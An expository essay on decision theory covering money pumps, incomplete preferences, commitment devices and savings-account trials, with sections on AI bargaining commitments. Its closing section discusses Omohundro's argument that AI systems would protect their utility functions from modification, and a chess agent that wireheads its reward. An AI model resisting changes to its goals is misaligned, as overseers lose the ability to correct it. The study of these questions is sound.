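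This pump works only on an agent whose preferences form a cycle. An agent with changing tastes, gaps in its preferences or unusual attitudes to risk may have no such cycle at any given moment, so an exploiter needs a different scheme for each kind of agent.

### Tastes that change

Suppose Miller and Yampolskiy's impatient agent, which values money t days away at 1/(1+t) of its face value, owns a claim to 16 on Tuesday. On Monday a dealer offers to exchange this for a claim to 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 0.5. The agent values the later claim at 10 and the earlier one at 8, so it pays. On Tuesday the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for another 0.5. The agent now values the Wednesday claim at 15 and would have 15.5 after the reversal, so it pays again. It ends up with its original 16, less 1 in fees.

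A sophisticated agent avoids this. On Monday it foresees that it will swap back, so it values the deal at −0.5 + 15.5/2 = 7.25, which is less than the 8 it expects from keeping its claim.

But the dealer can still make money from a sophisticated agent. Suppose the agent starts with the claim to 30 on Wednesday and knows that the dealer will offer 16 for it on Tuesday. The agent will accept, so on Monday its prospects are worth 8, rather than the 10 they would be worth if it kept the claim. The dealer offers to stay away on Tuesday for a fee of 1. The agent pays because that leaves it with 9 instead of 8, although it could have kept its claim for free by refusing on Tuesday.

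A resolute agent would refuse on Tuesday and pay nothing. So the money pump requires separability as well as a change of taste. Separability, which Gustafsson assumes and McClennen rejects, requires the agent to ignore its past plans and the options it no longer has.

The fee is also the price of a commitment device. If a stranger made the tempting offer and the dealer sold a lock, we would probably call the agent prudent for buying the lock.

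### Gaps in preferences

The diner with two interests values cake at 10 for pleasure and 0 for health, and salad at 0 for pleasure and 10 for health. She values a smaller cake at 9 for pleasure and 0 for health. She can't rank the salad against either cake. If an exploiter offers her salad for her cake, and then the smaller cake for her salad, she may accept both trades and end up with a smaller cake than she started with.

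She doesn't have to make both swaps, because she could refuse either one without going against her preferences. If each of her interests had a veto, pleasure would block the first swap. The pump works only if she is willing to accept anything that isn't worse than what she has.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a simple defence, which is never to choose anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. The diner has turned down the whole cake, so she keeps the salad.

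Thornley proves that this rule never makes her choose against her preferences, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows the offers in advance and that she can reason backwards from them. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because she likes it less than X. Choosing Z goes against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z. But then she also likes Z less than X, so she would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X and would not have turned it down.

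The rule's protection also depends on the diner's tastes staying the same. On Tuesday, the impatient agent who has refused to pay the dealer can sell its claim for 16. Under Monday's ranking, this sale is worth 8 and the deal it turned down is worth 9, but under Tuesday's ranking the sale is better. If the rule uses Tuesday's ranking, it permits the sale and gives no protection. If it uses Monday's, the agent has to act against what it now wants, whereas the diner only has to remember her past choices.

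Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for gaps. He first argues that the diner shouldn't swap her cake for salad, because she might then end up with the smaller cake and can't end up with anything she prefers to the whole one. He then exploits this caution with four offers, which she hears about in advance:

1. She can take the smaller cake, worth 9 to pleasure.
2. If she refuses, she can take an even smaller cake, worth 8.
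3. If she refuses again, she can take the salad.
4. If she refuses that too, she chooses between the whole cake and a wilted salad, worth 9 to health.

At the fourth offer, she could choose either option. Refusing the third would therefore risk leaving her with the wilted salad and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the fresh salad, so she would cautiously take the fresh salad. This means that the second offer would be a choice between the cake worth 8 and the fresh salad, and she could choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with the cake worth 8 and can't get her anything she prefers to the cake worth 9. She takes the cake worth 9, although she could have kept the whole cake by refusing every offer.

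Thornley's rule stops this pump as well. She won't take the wilted salad after refusing the fresh one, or the cake worth 8 after refusing the one worth 9. She can safely refuse the first offer, since she will end up with the whole cake or the fresh salad.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this policy, but he can't see what would be irrational about taking the wilted salad once the fresh one is gone. He may be right, but the diner doesn't need the policy to be required, because if she may choose either option, she may choose the safe one every time.

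### Can an agent keep its gaps?

Thornley is mainly interested in predicting what advanced AI systems will do. For years, writers on AI safety had cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available strategy in some respect and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cited. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve such losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

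Petersen (2023) proved a more general version of Thornley's claim in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent chooses from the plans it now finds acceptable, ruling out any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. If its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds for sophisticated choosers, even under uncertainty, and for naive choosers if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Sophisticated choice doesn't guarantee this without the rule against plans that were worse earlier.

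An agent like this might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict its behaviour as if it preferred hay, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. Petersen argues that such an agent is only carrying out a plan it was free to choose. If it meets options it had never considered, the rule may narrow its later choices, but only up to a limit set by how many options it can't compare with one another.

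A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* objected that this puts all the narrowing at the first step. That seems a fair description. After the first step, one utility function may fit everything the agent does, although we could not have used one to predict beforehand what it would choose.

An agent who avoids sure losses may still choose badly. Suppose a coin decides what the diner eats. The first gamble gives her cake on heads and salad on tails. The second gives her a better salad on heads, worth 11 to health, and a better cake on tails, worth 11 to pleasure. However the coin lands, she can't rank the two gambles' outcomes against each other. But the second gives her equal chances of two improved meals, and its expected value is 5.5 rather than 5 for both health and pleasure. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she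 must prefer the second gamble. If they are right, choosing the first would be a mistake, though not a sure loss. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents another puzzle about risk for agents like her and asks whether it shows that rational preferences have to be complete.

### Attitudes to risk

The third pump uses the Allais preferences. Suppose the agent has a 33% chance of $2,500, which pays out on tickets 2–34 of 100, and prefers this to a 34% chance of $2,400. The exploiter announces that if the winning ticket is one of 1–34, he will offer $2,400 in cash for what is by then a 33/34 chance of $2,500. The agent knows it would accept, so it effectively has a 34% chance of $2,400. The exploiter offers to cancel the exchange for $1. If the agent's preference is strong enough to be worth $1, it pays, and whichever ticket wins, it is $1 poorer than if it had refused both offers.

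This is Gustafsson's pump for independence, with numbers added. A naive agent loses differently. It starts with the 34% chance of $2,400, pays $1 to exchange it for the 33% chance of $2,500, and pays another $1 for the cash if its ticket is numbered 1–34. It ends up with its original gamble, less $1 or $2.

Neither version depends on completeness. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity do depend on it. That is true of the argument for the full independence axiom, but Gustafsson has a separate argument for a weaker form, which the Allais preferences also violate.

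Hammond reached a similar conclusion without an exploiter. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), he assumed that agents value acts by their consequences. He also required that in any finite decision tree, including what remains of a tree after some moves, one should be able to explain the result as a choice from the available results. Two trees that make the same results available must therefore lead to the same choice.

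The Allais preferences fail this test in Raiffa's two-stage draw. When tickets 35–100 pay nothing, the agent picks the $2,500 gamble before the draw but switches to the cash after the first stage, although the same two lotteries are available both times.

Preferences with gaps also violate Hammond's condition. Suppose the diner first chooses between salad and "one of the two cakes". She'll never end up with the smaller cake, because she prefers the whole one. But if she first chooses between the whole cake and "salad or the smaller cake", she might end up with the smaller one. So Hammond's condition implies a complete ordering as well as independence, and Hammond adds a continuity axiom to get expected-utility maximisation.

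According to Levi, Hammond thought that theorists could settle much of their disagreement about ordering and independence by taking seriously the consequentialism they already accepted. But Hammond's consequentialist condition also assumes separability. Someone who follows Thornley's rule cares only about what she gets to eat, but her choices still depend on what she has turned down. Hammond's argument therefore rests on the same assumption as the money-pump arguments. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), Hammond replaces the condition with one he considers an advance.

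Recent critics object to the same assumption. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that Gustafsson's agents ignore the past, although its example is the standard pump, which Gustafsson himself rejects. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that independence is stronger than rational choice requires. Its sequel, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, repeats that an agent can reject the axiom without being inconsistent, which is true if the agent sticks to its plans.

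Gustafsson argues that a rational agent can't escape a money pump by resolutely sticking to a plan. If the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, choosing against its ranking is irrational. If it changes its ranking in order to keep its plan, it concedes that the original ranking was at fault. If its plan makes it unable to deviate, it has an option that wasn't in the original problem, and this option could be too expensive to use. Finally, the agent might simply dislike being pumped, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because the loss is a sunk cost by the time it matters.

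Gustafsson acknowledges that this last reply depends on a view about what it is reasonable to care about. The view is plausible for someone who merely wants to avoid feeling foolish, but much less plausible for the parent who tossed a coin to decide which child gets a treat and refuses the loser another toss, because she takes the first toss into account to be fair, not to protect herself from exploitation.

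### Whose loss is it?

Two neighbours share a bench, and each pays a porter £5 to move it to their own side whenever it is on the other. After two moves the bench is back where it started and the porter has £10. This doesn't make either neighbour irrational, but they could avoid such losses by talking to each other.

The impatient agent's Monday and Tuesday selves are in much the same position. Gustafsson holds his agents' preferences constant, so his conclusions don't directly apply to these selves. But one of his principles even seems to support them: if a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. By the standard of separability, the Monday self was right to pay the dealer, and the Tuesday self would have been right to sell. So either it is irrational to have tastes that one knows will change, or the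 loss isn't a sign of irrationality. The first is hard to accept, since it would mean that anyone who expects parenthood to change what they want is irrational.

The selves still lose something, because they could have done better together. If the Tuesday self could promise to refuse the 16, the Monday self would get 10 instead of 9. The Tuesday self would be no worse off than if the Monday self paid the dealer, since she has the claim to 30 either way. But once the Monday self has kept the fee, the Tuesday self does better by selling. This is a failure to cooperate, and to call it irrational we would need a reason to judge the whole person rather than each self separately.

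The diner has less of an excuse for losing, because she has both interests throughout and can settle on a rule that serves both. The agent with Allais preferences has the least excuse, because it has no other self whose choices could explain the loss. Its one defense is that the exploiter's scheme works only on an agent that stops, halfway through, judging the gamble as a whole.

Missing a gain is weaker evidence of irrationality than paying for nothing. The veto committee in *Why Not Subagents?* misses gains that a contract would secure, but an expected-utility maximiser can miss gains too. Gustafsson imagines an endless series of offers that each add some money, where anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a fee. Wherever the maximiser stops, it could have had more by stopping a little later. Gustafsson therefore treats a loss as evidence of irrationality only when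 the agent pays for something it could have kept for free.

### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Money pumps also appear in an argument that advanced AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers. The reasoning is that developers will work hard to make these systems capable, and exploitable systems are less capable. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, thinks this argument fails.

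Nobody has found a money pump that works against agents for violating continuity. Someone who would never accept any risk of death for a small prize will pay a penny to avoid such a risk, however small. Gustafsson finds this almost as bad as being money-pumped, but the penny does buy a lower risk of death. Bales suggests that an AI system might behave this way if it gave infinite weight to preventing infinitely many people from suffering.

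Bales also doubts that competition removes exploitable preferences. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can give a board circular preferences. Elected governments change their preferences when a new party takes over. He presents these examples as suggestive only. A board may be safe from exploitation because its rules limit who can reopen a vote.

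Protection against money pumps is also less useful than it seems. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Fraudsters, blackmailers and better-informed investors can exploit a system without meeting these conditions, even if it satisfies the axioms. Protection has drawbacks too. Developers could use the same effort to improve, say, the system's understanding of finance. Maximising expected utility over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable. And a system with circular preferences may prefer not to have a successor without them, since the successor would pay to bring about some outcomes that the original likes less than the alternatives.

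Bales concludes that development may push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, but not necessarily very far. This applies especially to situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. He is less sceptical than Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works when the aim is to model a system's behaviour.

In the table, a sure loss means that the agent knows all the offers in advance and still pays for something it could have kept for free.

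| Type of agent | Way of choosing | Does a sure loss follow? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed, complete utility function | With foresight | No |
| Tastes that change predictably | Naive | Yes |
| Tastes that change predictably | Sophisticated | Yes, if someone can charge to keep a later temptation away |
| Tastes that change predictably | Resolute | No |
| Gaps in its preferences | Accepts anything that isn't worse, ignoring the past | It can, but nothing forces it |
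| Gaps in its preferences | Cautious and with foresight, ignoring the past | Yes, with Gustafsson's four offers |
| Gaps in its preferences | With foresight, and never takes an option worse than one it turned down | No |
| Gaps in its preferences | Every member has a veto | No, but it may miss gains |
| Violates independence | Naive | Yes |
| Violates independence | Sophisticated | Yes |
| Violates independence | Resolute | No |
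| Violates continuity only | With foresight | No, but it pays a fixed price for a tiny change in risk |

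## What makes a commitment bind, and how often it works

An agent that can't rely on resolve can use a commitment device, but one of its selves will eventually want to get out of it. The device works only if that self can't undo it alone or persuade anyone to help. The table sorts devices by what enforces them.

| What enforces it | Example | Who can undo it | When everyone still involved would agree to undo it |
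|---|---|---|---|
| A removed option | Savings that a bank won't release before a set date | The bank | When the saver wants the money and the bank loses nothing by paying early |
| A penalty or deposit | A fee for missing a payment | Whoever holds or collects the money | When the saver would pay more to be let off than the holder would lose by agreeing |
| Delegation | Ulysses' crew, or a program that moves money each month | The delegate, or anyone who can give it new instructions | When the delegate has no stake in the original plan |
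| Expected loss of trust | A promise to a friend | The people whose trust is at risk | When they would also lose by withdrawing their trust |

### Getting out of a commitment

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin described a device of the first kind, a savings account they had designed with a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a date or an amount and couldn't withdraw anything until they reached it. The bank made exceptions for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area, but nobody used one in the first six months. A client with an amount goal could also borrow the missing money for five minutes, reach the goal and withdraw everything, but Ashraf and colleagues found no evidence that anyone did this.

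Penalties are harder to enforce than they seem, because they have to be collected from people who have just failed to save. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested an account at another Philippine bank. Clients chose the fee they would pay if they fell three instalments behind. The opening deposit covered the minimum fee, but if a client chose a higher fee and then stopped paying in, the account might not hold enough to cover it. The fees went to charity because clients distrusted banks and would have been less likely to see a fee paid to the bank as a way of binding themselves.

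Even a fully funded penalty can fail if the person holding the money is willing to renegotiate. For the person with a present bias of 0.5, whose task costs 6 now and pays 10 a period later, doing the task is worth −1 when the time comes. Suppose she has left a deposit of 3 with a friend, who keeps it if she skips the task. Skipping would then lose her 3, so she does better by doing the task. But she could offer the friend 0.5 to return the rest of the deposit whatever she does. She would then skip the task and lose 0.5 instead of 1, and the friend would get 0.5 instead of nothing. Her earlier self would object to this deal but can no longer prevent it.

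The deposit binds her only if the friend would lose more by releasing her than the 1 she would pay to get out. That might be true if the friend cares about her long-term interests. A bank has a different reason to refuse, which is that a client who gets an exception will tell others.

A coalition's commitment can be easier to enforce because the other members are still present when one wants to leave. In the earlier example of two offers, each giving one member +5 and the other −1, the member facing the loss wants to cancel the contract and the other doesn't. If their utilities share a scale, she can't offer the other member enough to release her, because cancelling would save her only 1 and lose the other member 5. A threat to refuse all later offers after a breach is much weaker, because carrying it out would hurt both members. They would be tempted to start afresh, as people are after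 breaking a personal rule. To survive renegotiation, a punishment should leave the injured member better off than forgiveness would.

Delegation avoids the problem if the delegate won't bargain. Ulysses tells his crew beforehand to ignore whatever he says when he hears the Sirens. Arguing with a program is even less likely to work, but anyone who can edit the program can release the agent. It also can't distinguish a temptation from an emergency unless someone has programmed it to. Ashraf and colleagues offered clients automatic transfers into the new account, and only 2 of 202 accepted. Many said they didn't use their other accounts regularly enough.

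A commitment that relies on trust costs nothing to set up. A personal rule also relies on trust, but the people who might lose trust are one's own later selves. John's experiment incidentally shows how often people keep a commitment backed only by a signature and a face-to-face promise. Clients signed the instalment contract a week before a bank employee came to collect the opening deposit, so they had no money at stake until then. Of the 159 who signed, 45 never paid the deposit.

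### Commitments that depend on each other

Two agents may each be willing to bind themselves only if the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, the first number in each cell is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Alice commits to cooperating unconditionally, Bob will defect and get 5. She needs a commitment that depends on his, but such commitments can be circular. If each says "I'll cooperate if you do", they can keep their commitments either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If Alice commits to doing whatever Bob does, and Bob commits to doing the opposite of whatever Alice does, they can't both keep their commitments.

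The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way around this in *Program equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that chooses for them and can read the other player's program. Suppose Alice's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Bob submits the same program, both cooperate and get 3. If he submits anything else, Alice's program defects, and he gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, even though they play only once. This avoids circularity because the programs compare texts instead of predicting each other's behaviour.

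Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), showed how much conditional commitments can achieve in two-player games. They let each player choose from a set of commitment devices, with a rule fixing what every pair of devices does, so that any two choices have a definite result. Each player can also decline to commit. They proved that the equilibria of one such game can produce every pair of payoffs that meets two conditions:

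- *Feasible*: some lottery over the game's outcomes gives the players these expected payoffs.
- *Individually rational*: each player gets at least the amount that the other can't prevent them from getting. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player can always defect.

Mutual cooperation meets both conditions, but so do some very unequal arrangements. Suppose Alice's and Bob's devices use a shared lottery with a 60% chance that Alice cooperates while Bob defects and a 40% chance that both cooperate. Alice's expected payoff is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and Bob's is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. If Alice backs out, Bob's device defects and she gets 1, so she stays in. Conditional commitment makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely, and the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria, as with personal rules.

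Comparing texts is also fragile. If Bob's program has one extra space, Alice's program defects. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) uses simulation instead. Its program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 10%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs always cooperate, however differently they are written, because eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates immediately and the rest copy it. A program that always defects gets an average of only 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 against Oesterheld's program.

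All these results assume that each player can see the other's commitment, that the commitment they see is the one that will operate, and that nobody can change it afterwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, points out that some of this work also requires agents to verify how the other's commitment would have responded to commitments that nobody made. Otherwise an agent can't tell whether the other side would have backed down or is exploiting its offer.

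Successive selves don't meet these conditions. Jo, who has to study in two periods before her exam, can predict the plan her second self will follow but can't inspect it. The second self does know what the first one did, but by then the first can no longer respond. The diner's two interests are at least present at the same time. But people often misjudge their own motives, and nothing holds either interest to what it has agreed to, whereas a submitted program runs as written. An interest that has accepted fruit can still switch to cake when the cake arrives.

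Software subagents fit the theory better. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems might make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. The other side would still have to trust that the audited program is the one running, and therefore trust whoever controls the computer.

### When commitments clash

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of commitments that make things worse. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Because each side takes time to verify the other's demand, both may lock in 60% before either learns what the other has done, and the two demands can't both be met.

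Some added numbers show why an agent might take this risk. Suppose that if only one side locks in its demand, the other sees this and settles for 40, leaving 60 for the first. If neither locks in, they get 50 each, and if both do, they fight and get nothing. Let q be the probability that the other side locks in. Locking in is worth 60(1 − q), and waiting is worth 50(1 − q) + 40q, so locking in is better when q is below 1/5. If both sides reason this way and neither has a natural claim to go first, each locks in with probability 1/5. They fight once in 25 times on average, and each expects 48. Without the delay, whoever moved second would see the first demand and concede.

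The Center favours remedies called *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, the two sides could agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. The Center describes this as a kind of renegotiation. Renegotiation can therefore help two parties whose commitments conflict, even though the same flexibility undermines a dieter's commitment.

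However, softening the conflict can leave both sides worse off. Suppose the simulated war leaves each side with 30 instead of 0. If each side still locks in its demand with probability 1/5, each expects 49.2, slightly more than the 48 it expected with real war. But locking in is now less risky. If the other side locks in with probability q, locking in is worth 60(1 − q) + 30q, which is better than waiting whenever q is below 1/2. In the new equilibrium, each side locks in half the time, a quarter of encounters end in simulated war, and each side expects only 45.

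This is why the Center wants agents to make the same demands they would have made without the agreement. One version of the condition requires that an agent's demands not depend on whether its counterpart has joined. Another requires that they match what the agent would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't join. The Center leaves open which version the counterpart would insist on.

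### Savings accounts in the Philippines

Human trials show how people use simpler commitment devices, though they can't tell us much about programs that read each other. Ashraf and colleagues surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of their partner bank, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. One group would be offered the restricted account, one would get a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and one would be left alone. The restricted account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so a standard expected-utility maximiser with fixed tastes would have had no reason to open it. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28.4%) accepted.

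After a year, clients assigned to the offer had added 411 pesos more to their savings at the bank than those left alone, or about four-fifths of their starting balance. Some of this gain may have come from the visit. The gain over clients who were only encouraged to save was 288 pesos, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A few large balances make these averages noisy. Clients assigned to the offer were also 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all than those who were only encouraged, a statistically significant difference.

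Half of the accounts received no deposits after the first. Of the 62 clients who had set an amount goal, six reached it within the year. All six then put the money into another restricted account, although some could have earned more interest in a time deposit. When accounts with a date goal came due, 109 of 110 clients left their savings where they were. We'd expect this if the later self approved of the plan, though people also leave money in accounts out of inertia.

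John's experiment compared the same kind of account with a stricter one. Her team visited 913 people in low-income areas, most of them women who managed the household budget. A week later the bank offered everyone a free ordinary account containing 100 pesos and helped them write a plan for a coming expense, such as school fees. It then offered half of them the instalment account, which turned the plan into an obligation with a fee for default. It offered another quarter an account that only restricted withdrawals, and the rest nothing more.

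Of the people offered the instalment account, 27% took it up, compared with 42% for the withdrawal account. By the date each person had set, the instalment offer had raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos after fees, and the withdrawal offer by 148 pesos. People with neither offer saved 27 pesos. The effect of the withdrawal account was about 33 pesos a month, close to the 34 that Ashraf and colleagues found at a different bank. J-PAL (2021), a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, reviewed twelve randomised trials covering twenty-one commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

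Most people who opened an instalment account lost money. Of the 114 who opened one, 63 (55%) defaulted and paid a fee of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. The account still raised savings by an estimated 1,392 pesos per person who opened it, because the 51 who finished saved so much. The withdrawal account helped people less but also cost them less. Of its 92 clients, 79% never made a second deposit, and five reached the amount they had planned to save.

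### Commitments that were too weak

Someone whose child falls ill may be right to stop saving and pay the fee, and may have been right to sign up too. But such bad luck doesn't explain the pattern of defaults. It should arrive at a fairly steady rate, yet of the 63 clients who defaulted, 35 stopped immediately after the opening deposit, and only 10 had paid more than five instalments. Emergencies reported in a later survey were also too rare and too late to explain this.

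John thinks a likelier explanation is that people set the fee too low. Clients could choose any fee above a minimum, and 80% chose the minimum. In her model, the people most at risk are *partially sophisticated*, meaning they know they have a present bias but underestimate it.

The task example shows how this can do more harm than complete ignorance. The person's later self will halve the value of the future payment, but suppose she expects that self to multiply it by 0.55. She then predicts that the task will be worth 0.55 × 10 − 6 = −0.5 when the time comes, and sets herself a fine of 0.6 for skipping it. The task turns out to be worth −1, so she skips it and pays the fine. If she had expected to multiply the payment by 0.7, she would have thought she didn't need a fine, and would have skipped the task without paying anything.

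John argues that choosing an enormous fine to allow for this is risky, because people may sometimes have to pay it through no fault of their own. Suppose a person knows that her later self will count the payment of 10 at only a tenth of its value. The task will then be worth 1 − 6 = −5 to her, so she needs a fine of more than 5 to make her do it. If illness or an accident will prevent her from doing the task half the time, she expects to pay more than 2.5 in fines for an expected gain of 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. She should refuse the contract, so in this model a person may turn down commitment because she understands herself well.

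To test this, John measured self-knowledge in a way that didn't depend on who bought the device. She asked people to imagine winning ten free restaurant evenings, valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. The gap between the two answers measured how tempted they thought they were. Separate choices between earlier and later sums of money showed whether they had a present bias. Among people with a present bias, those who reported more temptation were less likely to open an instalment account, but chose higher fees if they did open one.

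The model predicts this, but the evidence is rather limited. The result about fees comes from 109 people. People who felt tempted by restaurants were also no more likely than others to show a present bias about money. Either people know very little about their own bias or one of these measures doesn't detect it.

John considered whether clients knew that their bias varied from day to day and were right about it on average. If so, few people would have signed up, and those who did would have chosen high fees and rarely defaulted. In fact, take-up wasn't particularly low, and the clients who signed up chose low fees and often defaulted.

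### Smokers, gyms and data entry

Default is common outside savings as well. Giné, Karlan and Zinman, in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. By John's account of their results, 11% of the smokers accepted, and the offer raised the chance of quitting by 3 percentage points. But 66% of those who accepted failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos. A little under 4% of all the smokers offered the account therefore accepted it and passed, which is consistent with the 3-point increase. The account seems to have helped some smokers quit, while about twice as many lost money.

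The table gives results from some of the trials that John compared.

| Commitment | Accepted the offer | Followed through, among those who accepted | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account with restricted withdrawals | 28% | 10% of those with an amount goal reached it within a year | Savings frozen |
| Instalment savings with a chosen fee | 27% | 45% completed the plan | 150–300 pesos |
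| Savings lost on failing a nicotine test | 11% | 34% passed | Savings lost |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% kept it | The stake, $58 on average |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | 14% | 34% went at least once | The price of the visits |
| Payments that depend on a sobriety test | 32–49% | 63% passed | 30–60 rupees a day |
| Data-entry contract that penalises missing a target | 36% | 97% met the target | Half the day's pay |

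These are different measures of success, and missing a target isn't always a loss. A smoker who fails the test may still have smoked less for six months. What the savers who stopped after one deposit gained from the money they put in is less clear.

The data-entry workers are the obvious exception. The researchers set a large penalty, and the workers chose cautious targets. John's savers chose both their targets and their penalties, and most took the smallest penalty allowed. This fits the idea that weak penalties cause many of the defaults, though typing for a day's wage differs from saving for four months in many other ways.

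Some cheaper commitment devices may work better. In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025) studied HIV testing in Malawi. Many people who put down money as a commitment to get tested lost it, whereas offering an ordinary appointment, with no deposit to lose, raised testing. An appointment may work because people don't like to let the clinic down, or just because it sets a time to go.

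### Does wanting a device show self-knowledge?

Economists often treat demand for commitment as evidence of sophistication. *Who Are I*, for example, infers from the popularity of commitment devices that some people want to carry out a plan their later selves would abandon.

Ashraf and colleagues found some support for this inference. In their survey, women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the restricted account. The effect for men was small and could have been due to chance. In John's experiment, present bias alone didn't predict who would open either account. People may also want to protect their savings from others. Those who faced heavy demands for money from relatives and neighbours were somewhat more likely to accept John's withdrawal account, which would keep the money from relatives as well as from their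 later selves.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) tested the inference more directly with contracts for going to the gym. Many people accepted a contract that penalised them for going too rarely, and they did exercise more. But about half of them also accepted a contract that penalised them for going too often. A self-control problem is unlikely to make someone want both. Some people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or felt that agreeing was the right thing to do. Demand for the contracts fell when people received information that made them more aware of their present bias.

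These findings are hard to reconcile with the model of successive selves as players in a game, at least if every self predicts the later ones correctly. Strotz's precommitter would buy only a device strong enough to hold her and would break it only after bad luck, while his spendthrift would never buy one. Many of John's clients fit neither type, since they paid for a device and then abandoned it almost immediately. The model can account for them if it distinguishes a person's actual present bias from the bias she expects to have, but an economist then has to measure both. Data on who buys commitment devices won't be enough, because a buyer may be sophisticated, partly sophisticated or confused.

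The distinction also matters for designing commitment devices. John's model implies that a minimum penalty helps partly sophisticated people only if it is high enough to change their behaviour or to put them off signing. The person who sets herself a fine of 0.6 would accept a minimum of 0.8, because she doesn't expect to pay it. She would then skip the task and lose 0.8 instead of 0.6. With a minimum of 1.1, she would do the task.

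## Changing one's own utility function as a commitment

Many of John's savers gave up because the fee they had chosen didn't outweigh what they wanted when an instalment fell due. If they could have changed what they would want, they wouldn't have needed a fee. The potential addict could use the same ability to keep her tastes as they are. She would then try the drug, stop, and get 10 instead of 6. People can control their future wants only crudely, but a program that can edit its own code might do it exactly, which is why much of the literature is about AI.

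The addict wants to preserve the utility function she has. It is harder to see why any agent would want to replace its own.

### The case for keeping it

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He later illustrated the argument with chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A system whose goal is to play good chess should resist changing that goal if it would play good chess less often with a different one.

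The argument depends on the agent judging a new utility function by its current one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a machine that makes paperclips and considers caring about thumbtacks instead. It still cares only about paperclips when it decides, so it chooses whichever goal it expects to produce more of them. A successor that wants thumbtacks will usually make fewer paperclips, so the machine usually has reason to keep its current goal, even if it doesn't value its utility function for its own sake.

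### Judging by present or future utilities

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a model. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also the utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the function it will have then.
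- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present function, but assumes it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present function and correctly predicts how its altered self will choose.

In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 in every situation. Suppose that, by its original utility function, it earns 0.6 per step by playing well but would earn only 0.1 after the change, when it would no longer have a reason to play well. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a steady stream of utility is worth ten times its value per step.

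| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | May do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

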